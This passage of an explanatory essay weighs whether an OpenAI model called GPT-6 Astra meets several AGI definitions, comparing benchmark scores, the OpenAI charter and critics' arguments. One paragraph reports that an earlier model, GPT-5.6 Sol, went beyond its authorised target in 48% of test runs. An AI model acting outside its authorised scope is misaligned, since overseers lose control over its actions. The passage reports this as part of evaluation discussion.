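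But ten players per game are far too few to place a system on a percentile scale. The games also require learning, problem solving and executive functions together, so a win can't be credited to any one of them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in the Australian magazine Information Age, says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. For a full profile, Astra and a representative sample of adults would have to take the same private tests, including tests of metacognition, attention and social cognition.

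A pass on this standard would cover more of the five competences than a perfect AGI score would. It would include direct tests of metacognition and executive functions, including planning and goal setting. The framework doesn't settle whether Astra needs a body, so testers would include motor skill only if they decided that it did. A company would still have to find out separately whether Astra could complete a long project or would start one unprompted.

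DeepMind's older "Levels of AGI" is clearer about autonomy because it grades autonomy on a separate scale from performance and generality. Aguilera Briones gives it his highest mark on this criterion for that reason. Under that scheme, a system could count as extremely capable even if people used it only to answer questions.

### OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must be able to do the work without a person directing each action. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, Astra made clear progress on the second requirement.

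| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Time per OSWorld 2.0 task | About 75 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in real software) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (multi-step workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |

None of these figures shows that Astra outperforms people, because they are success rates, not comparisons with workers. A company probably wouldn't describe an employee who failed nearly three workflows in five as highly autonomous, but we'd need to know how often people fail the same workflows. The Remote Labor Index does compare agents with professionals, and in July, before Astra came out, the best agent still fell short of the professional on most projects.

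The word "most" also creates a problem for a system without a body. Suppose, for illustration, that physical work makes up 40% of the value of all work. Software that does none of it would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the rest (50 ÷ 60) to exceed half of the total. The charter doesn't specify how to measure that value, or how much supervision a highly autonomous system may have. Brockman told Stratechery that people must keep oversight and control of AI forever. That is compatible with the charter if "autonomous" means working alone but still answering to someone, as a trusted contractor answers to a client.

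This is the only one of the three standards that directly requires long-horizon work and agency. To do the work well, a system that passed would presumably need good executive control and some ability to notice its own mistakes. It might still be unable to choose goals, because employers and clients could supply them all. Aguilera Briones adds that economic value isn't a cognitive property. A machine may replace a worker because it is cheap, even if it thinks much less well.

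Autonomy also depends on whether a system stays within its instructions when nobody is watching. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Live Science reports that OpenAI nevertheless abandoned the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but fell short of an employee's standard on Hong's office tasks, which matter more under the charter's definition.

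### Whether intelligence needs a body or autonomy

Some researchers think these standards are too high. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence, which they defined as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, judged against people, our clearest examples of it. They said a machine needn't be an expert in everything, because no person is. They pointed out that judges in a 2025 Turing test had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and that newer models did expert-level work in several fields.

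They then answered common objections, including that the models lack bodies and don't set their own goals. They argued that motor ability is separable from general intelligence, as Stephen Hawking's life shows. On autonomy, they compared a language model to the oracle at Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers, but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent even though it never acted unprompted. People usually have both intelligence and autonomy, but it doesn't follow that one requires the other.

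The oracle example is a persuasive reason not to require open-ended goal pursuit, but a less persuasive reason to leave out long-horizon work. An oracle could describe a perfect wedding, including a backup venue, and we still wouldn't know whether it could spend a month organizing one while suppliers cancelled and guests changed their minds. Showing that ability wouldn't require the oracle to choose its own goal, because the couple would have set it.

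The argument also gives Brockman and Huang little support. If models qualified in February, Astra qualifies too, but its release wasn't when AGI arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date even earlier. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI came with language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

The philosopher Edward Feser replied to the academics that they had no serious definition of intelligence and had fallen back on the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, a blog post from the same period, quotes him with approval and adds that a model remains code following a script, however complex its output. If Feser is right, no test of behaviour can establish intelligence, including the tests on the AGI score sheet,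 so his objection gives no reason to prefer a longer list of abilities to a shorter one. It also doesn't affect the practical question of what a system can do, since a system that successfully organises a wedding has done the job even if its intelligence is simulated.

Two veterans of AGI research raise testable objections. Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's standard seems too strict for human-level intelligence, because it requires a machine to learn better than people do. Goertzel would need to specify what counts as a creative spark.

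### What a pass would support

If Astra or a later model passes one of these standards, the weakest conclusion is that this system solved these items. To support even that conclusion, the testers have to keep the items private, record which tools and harness the system used, check that it didn't cheat, and test the same system throughout. Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, make sense only to a reader who knows about the harnesses.

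It's a larger step to conclude that the system has mastered the domains the items came from. One obstacle is chance. If a system solves *n* fresh items, drawn at random from a domain, without a single failure, the highest failure rate *q* that is still reasonably compatible with this result comes from

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

For 50 items, *q* is about 6%, and for 1,000 it is about 0.3%. A single travel puzzle therefore gives very little information about planning. A system may also solve the items in a way that won't work elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. Asking Hans more sums of the same kind wouldn't have exposed this, so investigators had to use questioners who didn't know the answers. An equivalent test for an AI system would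 change the format, wording or setting but keep the underlying problem the same.

Mastering the tested domains still wouldn't show that a system has the untested abilities. An examiner can assume a person has them because of patterns in human abilities, but those patterns don't carry over to machines, so the evidence would have to come from similar machines. If 40 comparable systems had met the definition and 38 of them could also manage a month-long project, it would be reasonable to expect the same of the next system that met it. If only 12 could, the next system would have to be tested. An argument that intelligence doesn't require some ability, such as the one in *Nature*, doesn't show whether a particular system has that ability.

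A system with every ability on the list might still fail at a job because it lacks information about the customers or can't identify whom to ask. The only good evidence that it can do real work is a trial in the job itself, long enough for early mistakes to have consequences, with a record of how much help the system needed.

That record should include the time spent checking the agent's work. Suppose a workflow takes an employee an hour, and an agent succeeds 41.4% of the time, as Astra did on AutomationBench. If she has to do the whole workflow herself whenever the agent fails, it saves her about 25 minutes per workflow on average (0.414 × 60), minus the time she spends checking. If checking takes half an hour, she would be better off without the agent. An agent that reliably reported its own failures would let her skip many of the checks, and could be worth using at the same success rate.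 An agent could also do well in the trial but fail a test of general intelligence, since a machine that handles invoices cheaply and well may be unable to do anything else.
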